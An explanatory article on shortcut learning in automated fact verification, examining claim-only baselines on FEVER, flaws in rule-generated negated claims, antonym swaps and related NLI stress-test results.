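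Most of InferSent's advantage over chance did not depend on outside knowledge. The model beat chance by 20.8 points with random word vectors, which contain no such knowledge, and by 24.0 points with GloVe. Even the 3.2-point difference may have little to do with facts. GloVe gives similar vectors to words with similar uses, so a model that has learned which label "unable" predicts can apply that to "incapable".

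The result leaves the question open for BERT, and Schuster and colleagues did not claim otherwise. They used InferSent because BERT's pretraining text included Wikipedia, the source of FEVER's claims. Claim-only BERT scored 7.6 points higher than InferSent with random vectors. If BERT uses wording at least as well as InferSent does, and the whole difference came from remembered facts, those facts would account for about a quarter of BERT's 28.4-point margin over chance. But BERT may also remember the answers to claims that InferSent got right from their wording, and we can't tell how often from the total scores. A cleaner test would be to train BERT on the claims starting from random weights, or to test the pretrained version on claims about invented people.

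The two routes also fail differently. Schuster and colleagues give the example "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was true until Simona Halep won the tournament in July 2019. A classifier relying on memory from before the win would keep answering SUPPORTS. One relying on "failed to" would always answer REFUTES, which was wrong before the win and correct afterward. A verifier that reads the current evidence would change its verdict.

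### Shortcut learning

A rule such as "answer REFUTES if the claim contains 'failed to'" is a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder test conditions, such as real-world scenarios.

Their simplest example is a network that learns to tell pictures of stars from moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures that followed this pattern but fell to chance when the positions changed. It had learned to classify the pictures by position, whereas a person would have used shape.

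Both rules work on the training pictures and on new pictures drawn in the same way (an independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d., test). Only the intended rule also works on pictures that differ systematically from the training set (an out-of-distribution test).

FEVER's development set is close to an i.i.d. test of wording, because the same annotators wrote the claims for every split. A verifier could therefore score high on it either by comparing claim and evidence or by reacting to "did not". Telling these apart requires claims in which the phrase appears with a verdict other than its usual one, such as a claim with "did not" that the evidence supports. Collecting more claims in the same way would not help, because even very large datasets contain shortcuts, as Geirhos and colleagues point out.

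The word "not" changes what a claim means, so a good verifier has to respond to it, whereas position in the comparison with stars and moons has nothing to do with being a star. The shortcut in verification is to respond to "not" in the same way whatever the evidence says. Trying to fix this by making a verifier ignore negation would therefore do harm.

### Does a given verifier use the shortcut?

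A high claim-only score shows that the dataset permits a shortcut, but a particular verifier may not use it, because the verifier also receives evidence and may learn to rely on that instead. Geirhos and colleagues make the same distinction between shortcut opportunities in the data and the decision rule a model learns. A low score does not rule out a shortcut, since a different classifier might find cues that the first one missed.

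Gururangan and colleagues went a step further and tested models that read both sentences. They called a test example Easy if fastText had labelled it correctly from the hypothesis alone and Hard if it had not. Then they compared the accuracy of three NLI models on the two groups:

| Model | SNLI Easy | SNLI Hard | MultiNLI Easy | MultiNLI Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 92.4% | 69.4% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
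| ESIM | 92.6% | 71.3% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 93.4% | 72.7% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

The MultiNLI figures are for familiar genres. The models lost between 21 and 30 points on the Hard examples, and Gururangan and colleagues concluded that they relied heavily on cues in the hypothesis. That is probably right, but the gap may overstate this reliance, because some Easy examples are easy for legitimate reasons, such as "animal" following from "dog". The Hard examples also contain cues, which can be misleading. If fastText correctly classifies the contradictions containing "no", the Hard examples with "no" are mostly entailment or neutral, and a model that relies on "no" as a sign of contradiction will do worse on them than by guessing. The three models still got well over half of the Hard examples right, so they must also have used the premises.

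A tester can use the same split on a verifier by dividing the development claims by whether the claim-only classifier got them right, then comparing the verifier's accuracy on the two groups.

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2020), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, calculated the model's loss on each example, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability, and correlated it with the loss of a model that saw only the biased part of the input. A strong correlation means that the same examples tend to be easy for both models. This suggests that both rely on the same shortcut but doesn't prove it, since some claims are easier than others for any reader.

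They also used the claim-only model to discourage the shortcut during training. In their "product of experts" method, the verifier's probability for each verdict *y* is multiplied by the claim-only model's, and training corrects the combined prediction:

$$p(y) \propto p_{\text{claim only}}(y)\cdot p_{\text{verifier}}(y)$$

Suppose the correct verdict is REFUTES and the verifier assigns a probability of one third to each verdict. If the claim-only model gives REFUTES 0.90, the combined probability is also 0.90 and the loss is only 0.11, so the verifier learns little from the example. If the claim-only model also assigns one third to each verdict, the loss is 1.10 and the verifier learns as usual. Claims whose wording reveals the verdict therefore have less effect on training. The claim-only model is discarded after training. The method remains in use. For example, *Product-of-Experts Training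 Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes a hypothesis-only model built on ELECTRA, another pretrained transformer.

### Other claim sets

On some datasets, adding evidence lowers the score. Thorne and Vlachos repeated their RoBERTa comparison on MultiFC, which collects claims from fact-checking websites, and on Liar-Plus, a set of political claims:

| Dataset | Claim only | Claim and second text |
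|---|---|---|
| MultiFC | 46.02% | 44.83% |
| Liar-Plus | 28.74% | 20.48% |
| Liar-Plus, two classes | 72.59% | 70.48% |
| FEVER | 61.50% | 88.93% |

Their explanation is that FEVER is the only one of the three datasets that requires evidence for its verdicts. In the other two, the second text does not really serve as evidence, and the clues in the claims reflect political viewpoints more than annotators' habits. The strength of those clues is hard to judge because Thorne and Vlachos give no majority baseline for either dataset.

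MultiFC's evidence also has problems. *Automatic Fake News Detection* (2022) used MultiFC's claims from PolitiFact and Snopes, with the top ten Google News results for each claim as evidence. Such results can be irrelevant or give away a fact-checker's verdict. Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021), in a different paper with the same main title, found that models for political fact-checking usually did best with the evidence alone, and that adding the claim made no difference or made them perform worse.

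These results conflict only in part, because whether the claim or the evidence alone is more predictive varies by website. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) reports that a claim-only BERT beat an evidence-only one on Snopes claims when the evidence did not leak the verdict, while the evidence-only model did much better on PolitiFact claims. An evidence-only classifier is therefore a useful addition to the claim-only test. If either performs nearly as well as the full model, the dataset is a poor test of whether a model can compare a claim with evidence.

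Claims alone can also reveal the label outside Wikipedia. SciFact is a set of scientific claims whose negations were written by hand. In an experiment in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), a model trained on SciFact's claims alone scored well above chance, but training on automatically generated claims and negations brought the score on SciFact's development set close to chance. The generated claims may lack the giveaway wording, or they may differ too much from SciFact's for the model to apply what it learned. Testing the model on held-out generated claims would help to separate these explanations.

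### Language models without evidence

Recent work tends to prompt large language models with a claim and no evidence, rather than train a classifier on claims. A model that has not trained on FEVER's labels has not learned its annotators' habits from them, so its score mostly reflects its knowledge of the world. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) prompted Meta's Llama 3.1 this way, and it answered "Not Enough Evidence" for nearly half of the claims and gave a verdict on the rest.

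A model can do well using only what it learned in training. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) evaluates models on nine claim sets using PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, on a scale of 0 to 100. The chance level of PR-AUC depends on the class sizes, so these scores cannot be compared with the accuracies above. With one method, the small model Phi-4-mini averaged 69.1 without retrieved documents and 76.5 with them. Documents raised its score on the real-world claims of AVeriTeC from 53.0 to 72.0 but made almost no difference on the Cities set (96.0 without, 95.0 with). GPT-4.1, a much larger model, averaged 84.0 without documents.

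A model that knows the answer may ignore the evidence even when it has some. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, tested this by asking a model for a verdict and the sentences that justified it, deleting those sentences, and asking again over several rounds. A verifier that depended on its evidence would switch to NOT ENOUGH INFO once the evidence was gone. They measure the first reaction as

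$$\text{immediate sensitivity} = 1 - \frac{a_1}{a_0}$$

where $a_0$ is accuracy before any deletion and $a_1$ is accuracy after the first. For claims whose original verdict is SUPPORTS or REFUTES, a value of 1 means that the model gave up all its verdicts, and 0 that deletion had no effect on accuracy.

On FEVER, Llama models often kept their verdicts after the sentences supporting them were deleted. For the claim "Queen is a British rock band formed in London", one model kept its verdict and cited an unrelated sentence. Deng and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf language models rely more on what they learned in training than on the evidence they receive. Some of the kept verdicts may be justified, because FEVER's annotators did not mark every sentence that could support a verdict, and a model may find another one after the first deletion. This explanation becomes less plausible with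 each round of deletion, as less evidence remains.

However, deleting the evidence cannot show why a model keeps its verdict. A model that still answers REFUTES may have learned the fact in training, or it may be reacting to the words "did not". A claim such as "Lily James did not fail to appear on TV" can distinguish these cases, because a model that learned about her career should answer SUPPORTS, while one reacting to "did not" should answer REFUTES.

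## Adding and removing negation, and labelling the result

Claims like the reworded one about Lily James are slow to write by hand because someone has to find evidence for each claim and choose its verdict. Thorne and Vlachos avoided both tasks by using rules to edit existing FEVER claims, keeping the evidence, and deriving each new verdict from the old one. Their rules turned 2,708 development claims into 29,495 new ones. For negated claims, this labelling is reliable only if the new claim is the exact opposite of the original, and some of the published rules break that condition.

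### Rules for the *Bullitt* claim

Thorne and Vlachos began by counting bigrams in the training claims. They ignored the verdicts because they wanted wording that would match as many claims as possible. Thorne's doctoral thesis, *Evidence-based verification and correction of textual claims* (2022), lists 14,254 occurrences of "is a", 3,173 of "was born", 2,534 of "an American" and 1,336 of "starred in".

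For each common form they wrote a regular expression, a search pattern with slots that capture whatever text fills them. In the pattern `(.+) is a (.+)`, each `(.+)` is a slot for one or more characters. Applied to "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni", it captures "Bullitt" (call this X) and "movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" (call this Y). A template then puts X and Y into a new sentence:

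| Kind of rule | Template | Result | New verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | There is a Y, it is called X | There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni, it is called Bullitt | REFUTES |
| Simple negation | X is not a Y | Bullitt is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni | SUPPORTS |
| Complex negation | There is not a Y called X | There is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni called Bullitt | SUPPORTS |

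If the original verdict is SUPPORTS, both kinds of negation change it to REFUTES.

A simple negation negates the verb phrase and changes little else, as when "X was an Y" becomes "X was not an Y". Some simple negation rules also add "definitely" or "certainly". A complex negation also rewords the claim. One rule turns "X was directed by Y" into "There is a movie called X which wasn't directed by Y". A verifier can fail on a complex negation because of the negation, the unfamiliar wording, or both.

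Patterns can easily capture too much. The "directed by" rule works for "Bullitt was directed by Phillip D'Antoni", but a version loose enough to match the original wording would take "Bullitt is a movie" as the title and produce "There is a movie called Bullitt is a movie which wasn't directed by Phillip D'Antoni". Some of the templates printed in Thorne's thesis also have their slots in the wrong order. Taken literally, one of them gives "There is not a Bullitt called movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni".

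The first version of the method had 65 rules (23 rewordings, 19 simple negations and 23 complex negations), and the thesis has 103. Several rules apply to the same claim, so each matched claim in the first experiment produced about 11 new ones. These share the original claim's names, its evidence and any mistake in its label, so the 29,495 claims are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent claims would be.

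### When reversing the verdict is correct

Write *E* for the evidence, *C* for the original claim and *C′* for the edited one. Treating FEVER's verdicts as strict logic, which is a simplification, SUPPORTS means that *E* guarantees *C*, and REFUTES means that *E* guarantees not-*C*:

$$\text{SUPPORTS: } E \models C \qquad \text{REFUTES: } E \models \neg C$$

If *C′* means exactly the same as not-*C*, reversing the verdict is always correct. Many edits that look like negations are stronger or weaker than that:

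| Edited claim | Original was SUPPORTS | Original was REFUTES |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to not-*C* | REFUTES | SUPPORTS |
| Stronger than not-*C* | REFUTES | Cannot be inferred |
| Weaker than not-*C* | Cannot be inferred | SUPPORTS |

The published template that turns "X was born in Y" into "X was never born" produces a stronger claim than the exact negation. FEVER's guidelines use a sentence giving Colin Firth's date of birth as 10 September 1960. That sentence supports "Colin Firth was born in 1960" and refutes "Colin Firth was never born", so reversing the label works. But the template also turns the false claim "Colin Firth was born in 1961" into "Colin Firth was never born", and reversing the label then gives SUPPORTS, although the evidence refutes the new claim. The error arises because the template drops the date. "Colin Firth was not born in 1961" keeps the date and is correctly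 labelled SUPPORTS.

Thorne's full list of rules restricts "was never born", "never died" and "has not died" to claims whose original verdict is SUPPORTS. The 2019 table of example rules gives the "was never born" template without this restriction, and the accompanying text describes verdicts reversing in both directions. If the 2019 experiments applied the rule to REFUTES claims, every resulting claim had the wrong label.

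Other templates in the full list have the same problem but are not restricted. One turns "X was directed by Y" into "There is a director, Y, who was not involved in the production of X". The claim that Phillip D'Antoni directed *Bullitt* is false, but he produced the film, so the new sentence is also false and the reversed verdict, SUPPORTS, is wrong. Another template turns a claim about a date of birth into "1961 is not the approximate time at which the person Colin Firth was born". Firth was born in 1960, so 1961 is a fair approximation and the new sentence is false.

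A rule restricted to SUPPORTS claims can still produce wrong labels. Two of the "simple negations" replace "an American" with "a Canadian" or "a French" and change the label from SUPPORTS to REFUTES. But dual citizenship is possible, as with "Shakira is Canadian", so evidence that an actor is American does not refute the claim that he is Canadian. These edits also contain no negation, so a verifier's errors on them are weak evidence of how it handles "not".

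Only a minority of the claims contain such mistakes. In their survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) write that the rules produce grammatical and consistently labelled claims, and in Thorne's blind check of a sample, about 96% of the simple negations and 88% of the complex ones passed. But the errors are not random. Most of those above label a false negated claim SUPPORTS, so a verifier that correctly answers REFUTES is marked wrong and appears to be reacting to the word "not".

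### Scope, "never", "only" and claims with several parts

The scope of a negation is the part of the sentence it denies. If a claim asserts both A and B, its opposite is that at least one of them is false:

$$\neg(A \wedge B) \equiv \neg A \vee \neg B$$

"Bullitt is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" would be true if *Bullitt* were a play or if someone else had directed it. The complex template produces "There is a movie called Bullitt which wasn't directed by Phillip D'Antoni", which is stronger because it is true only if *Bullitt* is a film and D'Antoni didn't direct it. Both claims are true. But if the original claim named the wrong director for a television series, the complex template would produce a claim that the series is a movie, which would be false whoever directed it.

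Adding "not" to a refuted claim may not make it true if the claim contains more than one fact. FEVER limited this problem by asking annotators to put a single fact in each claim, but its guidelines include "George Washington was a soldier, born in 1732". If an annotator changed the year to 1742, the evidence would refute the claim because of the date alone. Adding "not" gives "George Washington was not a soldier, born in 1742", which most readers would take to deny that he was a soldier while keeping the wrong year. Both parts are then false, so the correct verdict is still REFUTES. A tester can avoid this by negating only the part that the evidence contradicts ("George Washington was a soldier, but he was not born in 1742") or by putting "It is not true that" before the whole claim.

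Negating a claim with "never" is risky when the claim contains a time or a place. Under the guidelines, evidence can refute "Neil Armstrong was an astronaut in 2013", because he was dead by then. "Neil Armstrong was not an astronaut in 2013" therefore correctly flips the label, but "Neil Armstrong was never an astronaut" is false, like the original claim. When a claim has no such limit, "never" can be an exact negation, as when "Obama has been to the UK" becomes "Obama has never been to the UK".

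A tester can also weaken a claim by adding detail while negating it. David Schwimmer finished acting in *Friends* in 2004, so the evidence supports "David Schwimmer finished acting in Friends". "David Schwimmer did not finish acting in Friends in 2005" is also true, so reversing the verdict to REFUTES would be a mistake, even though the sentence looks like a negation of the first claim.

"Only" is strongly associated with REFUTES in FEVER, and it is tempting to treat it as another negation. However, it makes two assertions at once. "Schindler's List won only five Academy Awards" means that the film won five and that it won no more. The film won seven, and FEVER's annotators counted anyone who had won five awards as also having won three. Deleting "only" therefore has different effects on different claims:

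| Claim with "only" | Verdict | After deleting "only" |
|---|---|---|
| Schindler's List won only five Academy Awards | REFUTES | SUPPORTS |
| Schindler's List won only seven Academy Awards | SUPPORTS | SUPPORTS |
| Schindler's List won only nine Academy Awards | REFUTES | REFUTES |

A rule that uses only the claim and its old verdict cannot distinguish the first row from the last, so someone has to check the evidence. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues encountered this problem with automatically learned rules in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*. Some of the rules deleted "only" and kept the old verdict, which left claims with the wrong label.

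### NOT ENOUGH INFO claims

If the evidence neither supports nor refutes a claim, an exact negation should leave the verdict at NOT ENOUGH INFO. For example, evidence that doesn't show whether "Shakira is Canadian" is true can't settle "Shakira is not Canadian" either. Thorne and Vlachos nevertheless applied their negating rules only to SUPPORTS and REFUTES claims. According to Thorne's thesis, this was because negating NOT ENOUGH INFO claims would require annotators to look for evidence again.

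That caution makes sense because many of their rules are not exact negations. If the only evidence is Colin Firth's date of birth, the claim that he was born in London is labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO. The template turns it into "Colin Firth was never born", which the same evidence refutes. A program cannot detect this change of label because NOT ENOUGH INFO claims come with no recorded evidence.

If NOT ENOUGH INFO claims are left out, the negated test set has only two correct verdicts, while the verifier can still choose among three. A verifier that defaults to NOT ENOUGH INFO for oddly worded claims then gets every such claim wrong. The test also misses a useful case. A verifier that answers NOT ENOUGH INFO to "Shakira is Canadian" but REFUTES to "Shakira is not Canadian" is probably reacting to "not". Testers who use only exact negations can include such pairs as label-preserving edits.

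### Four cases of adding and removing negation

Removing a negation can turn a refuted claim into a supported one. FEVER's guidelines give "Schindler's List received no awards" as a claim refuted by the film's seven Academy Awards, and the edited claim "Schindler's List received awards" is supported. The rules that Thorne and Vlachos published only add negation, so a tester has to write the removal rules. It also helps to exclude claims that already contain a negation before adding one, because a template for "starred in" would otherwise turn "X never starred in Y" into "X never did not star in Y".

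Now imagine a verifier that ignores the evidence, answers REFUTES whenever a claim contains a negation, and otherwise answers SUPPORTS, the most common verdict in training. This is how it does on the edited claims:

| | Original verdict SUPPORTS | Original verdict REFUTES |
|---|---|---|
| **Negation added** | "Lily James has not been on TV." Correct verdict: REFUTES. The verifier answers REFUTES and is **right by luck**. | "Bullitt is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni." Correct verdict: SUPPORTS. The verifier answers REFUTES and is **wrong**. |
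| **Negation removed** | "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni", made from the negated version. Correct verdict: REFUTES. The verifier answers SUPPORTS and is **wrong**. | "Schindler's List received awards." Correct verdict: SUPPORTS. The verifier answers SUPPORTS and is **right by luck**. |

This verifier changes its answer in all four cells, so a changed verdict after an edit is not evidence that a model has understood the negation. Testing only on negated SUPPORTS claims would be worse, because the verifier would score 100%.

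The verifier's accuracy also stays the same after the edit. It was already wrong about the original *Bullitt* claim, which has no negation and which it would label SUPPORTS, and it is wrong about the negated version too. So a pure cue-reader cannot produce a large drop in accuracy. A drop means that the model was doing something better than this on the original claims. Here is what four idealised verifiers would score if negation were added to equal numbers of SUPPORTS and REFUTES claims:

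| Behaviour | Before | After | After, originally SUPPORTS | After, originally REFUTES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks only for a negation | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Reads the evidence, but answers REFUTES to any negated claim | 100% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Reads the evidence, but overlooks "not" | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reads the evidence and the negation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Overall accuracy separates some of these behaviours, but the split by original verdict is needed to recognise a verifier that ties negation to REFUTES.

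Examples of removing negation from a SUPPORTS claim are the hardest to find in FEVER. The dataset probably has few true negated claims, since "did not" is strongly associated with the REFUTES label.

### Accuracy before and after negation

Thorne and Vlachos tested six full systems and two classifiers that were given oracle evidence. The "before" figures below cover only the original claims that matched a negation rule, and the "after" figures cover the claims generated from those. NSMN, HexaF, Athene and Papelo were the top four entries in the 2018 competition, and all of these results are now historical.

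| System | Simple negation, before | After | Complex negation, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention, oracle evidence | 89.03% | 56.97% | 88.50% | 48.85% |
| ESIM, oracle evidence | 88.65% | 57.93% | 86.49% | 53.91% |
| Decomposable attention, TF-IDF search | 68.18% | 53.58% | 66.96% | 47.70% |
| ESIM, TF-IDF search | 61.29% | 48.70% | 59.56% | 47.77% |
| NSMN | 75.54% | 53.72% | 75.24% | 44.49% |
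| HexaF | 82.17% | 56.63% | 82.36% | 49.96% |
| Athene | 71.52% | 56.95% | 71.21% | 53.00% |
| Papelo | 68.54% | 42.87% | 69.27% | 30.02% |

The rows with oracle evidence are the easiest to interpret, because the edits can also disrupt a system's search for evidence. Across all the rules, the share of correct evidence sentences Papelo found fell from 68.72% to 48.49%. With oracle evidence, ESIM lost about 31 points on simple negations and 33 on complex ones. Its accuracy was then just above the 50% that random guessing between SUPPORTS and REFUTES would get if the two were equally common.

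Every system scored lower on complex negations than on simple ones. Part of this gap comes from the rewording, since label-preserving rewrites alone lowered the two oracle classifiers' scores by 12 and 16 points.

These figures do not show whether the models treated negation as a sign of REFUTES, because Thorne and Vlachos did not split them by original verdict. If *s* is the share of edited claims that were originally SUPPORTS, the overall accuracy is

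$$a = s\,a_S + (1-s)\,a_R$$

where $a_S$ and $a_R$ are the accuracies on negated claims that were originally SUPPORTS and REFUTES. Suppose *s* is one half. ESIM's 57.93% could then mean that it got every negated SUPPORTS claim right and only 16% of the negated REFUTES claims, or that it got 58% of each. The first would be strong evidence of the shortcut and the second would be evidence of general confusion.

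It is possible to rule out that ESIM simply overlooked the word "not". A model that keeps its original verdict on an edited claim can only be right if it was wrong before, and ESIM was wrong on about 11% of the original claims. To reach 57.93% afterwards, it must have changed its verdict on at least 46% or so of the edited claims. (This assumes that each original claim counts about equally in the two figures, which may not hold exactly, since some claims match more rules than others.)

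Thorne and Vlachos's results for individual systems don't fit the simple cue explanation well. Athene mostly labelled the edited claims SUPPORTS, the opposite of what a model that ties "not" to REFUTES would do. Papelo mostly labelled them NOT ENOUGH INFO, which can never be right on the negated claims and largely explains its score of 30.02%. Thorne and Vlachos suggest that the models may depend on word overlap, a pattern already known from natural language inference. A negated claim shares nearly all its words with the original, so a model that relies on overlap will tend to give both the same verdict.

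Better pretraining reduced the loss in accuracy but did not prevent it. In Thorne's thesis, oracle accuracy over all three kinds of rule fell from 76.82% to 49.15% for ESIM, from 85.37% to 61.96% for BERT, and from 86.92% to 67.37% for RoBERTa.

More recent work on language models does provide the split by label, for a related task. Seo, Moon and Lim (2025), in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, asked models whether a text was faithful to the information supplied with it or "hallucinated". They had GPT-4o add "not" once to each text and assign the new label. They kept an example only if three further runs of GPT-4o all approved both the negation and the label, then balanced the labels in most of the sets and inspected the result by hand. Of 6,257 pairs, 1,950 remained. Because the balancing also discarded examples, this drop does not measure how often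 the labelling failed.

On 1,200 of these pairs, half of them hallucinated, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 63% to 51% after negation. The model correctly identified 578 of the 600 hallucinated texts but only 39 of the 600 faithful ones, so it was calling nearly every negated text hallucinated rather than guessing. If "hallucinated" is treated as equivalent to REFUTES, a verifier that answers REFUTES to any negated claim would be expected to produce this pattern.

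The result comes from a small model (the four that Seo and colleagues tested have between 4 and 8 billion parameters), and hallucination detection uses different texts and labels from fact verification, so larger models may behave differently on FEVER. But the analysis is easy to repeat on FEVER, because a tester who creates negated claims by rule already knows the verdict of each original claim.

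## Swapping antonyms and adding words tied to a verdict

A verifier may misjudge a negated claim because it associates "not" with REFUTES, or because it overlooks the negation when nearly every other word matches the evidence. Two other edits help separate these explanations. Replacing a word with its antonym tests whether the verifier detects a change in meaning without a negation word. Adding true wording that contains "did not" or "only" tests whether it reacts to those words alone.

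### Which opposites reverse a verdict

Dictionaries list many kinds of word pairs as antonyms, but only some reliably reverse a verdict when swapped. With contradictories, such as "alive" and "dead" for a person, exactly one is true. Contraries, such as "hot" and "cold", cannot both be true but can both be false, since a lake may be lukewarm. Alternatives, such as "Colombian" and "Canadian", can both be true.

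| Pair | Original verdict SUPPORTS | Original verdict REFUTES | Original verdict NOT ENOUGH INFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictories | REFUTES | SUPPORTS | NOT ENOUGH INFO |
| Contraries | REFUTES | Check the evidence | Check the evidence |
| Alternatives | Check the evidence | Check the evidence | Check the evidence |

Contraries cause the same trouble as "was never born" because "cold" is a stronger claim than "not hot". Evidence that a lake is lukewarm refutes both "The lake is hot" and "The lake is cold". Evidence that it is not cold refutes "The lake is cold" but leaves "The lake is hot" undecided.

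Whether swapping an antonym changes the verdict can depend on the rest of the claim. FEVER's guidelines include a sentence calling *Schindler's List* "the recipient of seven Academy Awards (out of twelve nominations)", Best Picture among them. Swapping "won" for "lost" in "Schindler's List won the Academy Award for Best Picture" changes the verdict from SUPPORTS to REFUTES, because a nominee either wins or loses a particular award. The same swap in "Schindler's List won five Academy Awards" leaves the verdict at SUPPORTS, because FEVER counts a film with seven awards as having won five, and the film also lost five of its twelve nominations.

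Under the guidelines, evidence for an alternative value refutes a claim only if a single value is possible. Thorne and colleagues use place of birth as their example. Evidence that an actor was born in London refutes the claim that she was born in Paris. A person can have several citizenships, so swapping "Colombian" for "Canadian" in a supported claim about Shakira gives NOT ENOUGH INFO.

Replacing place names needs extra care because one place can contain another. *HoVer* (2020), a dataset of claims that need evidence from several Wikipedia articles, barred its annotators from replacing one location with another. Changing "Manhattan" to "New York", for instance, may leave the claim true, and judging the new claim requires the outside fact that Manhattan is in New York.

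FEVER's rules also exclude many gradable words, which are the usual source of contraries. Annotators could flag claims containing "many", "several", "rarely" or "barely" as ambiguous, along with claims that a person is "popular" or "famous". FEVER would probably not have accepted a claim made by swapping "famous" for "obscure". The annotators also agreed to flag anything related to death, so "alive" and "dead", the textbook contradictories, are a poor choice for FEVER.

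FEVER's guidelines use "Water occurs artificially" as an antonym example. Evidence that water occurs naturally doesn't strictly refute this claim, because water can occur both ways. The guidelines still let annotators treat evidence with the opposite meaning as a refutation, and a verifier trained on their labels may have learned to do the same. Testers can avoid this problem by using claim-evidence pairs that get the same label under strict logic and FEVER's rules.

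A program that swaps antonyms must also leave names unchanged. In *FACTEVAL* (Mamta and Cocarascu, 2025), a robustness test for fact verifiers, an automatic synonym edit turned the film title "A Good Day to Die Hard" into "A nice Day to Die Hard". An antonym swap would make it "A Bad Day to Die Hard", and the claim would be about a film that does not exist.

### How word overlap pulls towards SUPPORTS

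The Best Picture claim with "won" and the one with "lost" each share seven of their nine words with the evidence, if the page title counts as evidence and "Award" counts as a match for "Awards". The overlap is equal because the evidence contains neither verb. A verifier that relied on overlap would give both claims the same verdict, probably SUPPORTS because the overlap is so high.

A model might learn to rely on word overlap between claim and evidence because overlap is a useful clue in FEVER. Annotators wrote the original claims from Wikipedia sentences, so true claims tend to reuse Wikipedia's words. False claims made by substitution often contain a word that the evidence lacks. An antonym swap makes a claim false but keeps most of its words, so it still looks like a true claim.

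Word overlap also helps to reveal NOT ENOUGH INFO claims, though how much depends on the text used in place of their missing evidence. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) reports that a simple classifier using only length and word overlap scored 0.77 on a FEVER subset with placeholder text, 0.54 with random irrelevant text and 0.41 with near misses from a keyword search. When a swap changes the verdict to NOT ENOUGH INFO, as in the Shakira example, keeping the evidence fixed avoids adding this clue.

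The best measurements of how strongly such words sway a model's predictions come from natural language inference (NLI). In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) sorted 100 errors that a strong model made on MultiNLI. They attributed 29% to word overlap, 13% to negation words and 5% to antonyms, then built a separate test set for each weakness.

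For antonyms, their program chose an adjective or noun in a sentence from the MultiNLI development set, inferred its sense from the surrounding words, and replaced it with an antonym from WordNet, a lexical database that records relations between words. The original sentence became the premise and the edited one the hypothesis, as with "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story". Every pair was labelled a contradiction.

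Three annotators checked 100 of the pairs, and at least two of them agreed with the label on 86%, so a perfect model would have scored about 86%. The six models that Naik and colleagues tested scored between 6.3% and 36.4% on pairs from familiar genres. Five of the six scored far below the 33% expected from random guessing, so their errors weren't random. On average, 86.4% of the errors were wrong predictions of entailment, the NLI counterpart of SUPPORTS.

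The models found relational pairs (such as "buy" and "sell") and contraries hard, but they also failed on many contradictories. Naik and colleagues classified the antonyms in 100 examples that both their best and worst models got right, and in 100 that both got wrong. Of the successes, 99 involved contradictories. The failures included 73 contradictories, 20 relational pairs and 7 contraries.

Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, tested decomposable attention and ESIM, two architectures also used as FEVER verifiers. They made each hypothesis by replacing one word or short noun phrase in a premise from SNLI's training set. Every new word also occurred in SNLI's training data, so unfamiliar vocabulary could not explain a failure. After three crowd workers checked each pair, 8,193 pairs remained, of which 7,164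 were contradictions.

Decomposable attention's accuracy fell from 84.7% on the ordinary SNLI test set to 51.9% on the new one, and ESIM's fell from 87.9% to 65.6%. Glockner and colleagues estimated human accuracy at 94.1%. The table shows some of the categories and the verdict each swap would give under FEVER's rules if the original claim were supported.

| Swap | Decomposable attention | ESIM | Verdict under FEVER's rules |
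|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms (loves, dislikes) | 41.6% | 70.4% | REFUTES if both cannot be true |
| Nationalities (Greek, Italian) | 37.5% | 35.9% | Usually NOT ENOUGH INFO |
| Countries (Mexico, Peru) | 15.2% | 25.4% | REFUTES for a birthplace, usually NOT ENOUGH INFO for a visit |
| Numbers (five, seven) | 53.5% | 75.5% | For awards won, SUPPORTS if the number falls, REFUTES if it exceeds the true total |
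| Synonyms (happy, joyful) | 97.5% | 99.7% | SUPPORTS |

The last column differs from the NLI labels because SNLI annotators were told to assume that both sentences describe the same event. Under that assumption, "The president visited Alabama" contradicts "The president visited Mississippi". The assumption doesn't apply in FEVER, where a president could have visited both states. Examples made from Glockner and colleagues' word lists therefore need to be relabeled for a FEVER test.

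The near-perfect scores on synonyms are less impressive than they look, because a model that answers "entailment" whenever only one word differs would get every synonym right and every antonym wrong. Glockner and colleagues reach the same conclusion because the neural models beat a simple WordNet lookup on synonyms but did much worse on contradictions.

Word vectors explain part of the failure. "Hot" and "cold" appear in similar contexts, so their vectors are similar, and decomposable attention can treat them as a match. It classified 46.2% of contradicting pairs correctly when their vector similarity was between 0.5 and 0.6, but only 20.2% when it was above 0.9.

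ESIM was right on 40.2% of the antonym swaps that never appeared in its training contradictions, 70.6% of those that appeared one to four times, and 98.5% of those that appeared at least 100 times. The model was memorising individual pairs of opposites, so its average score over all antonyms reflects the tester's choice of pairs more than the model. Scores for a FEVER verifier are easier to interpret if the tester reports pairs from the verifier's training data separately from new ones.

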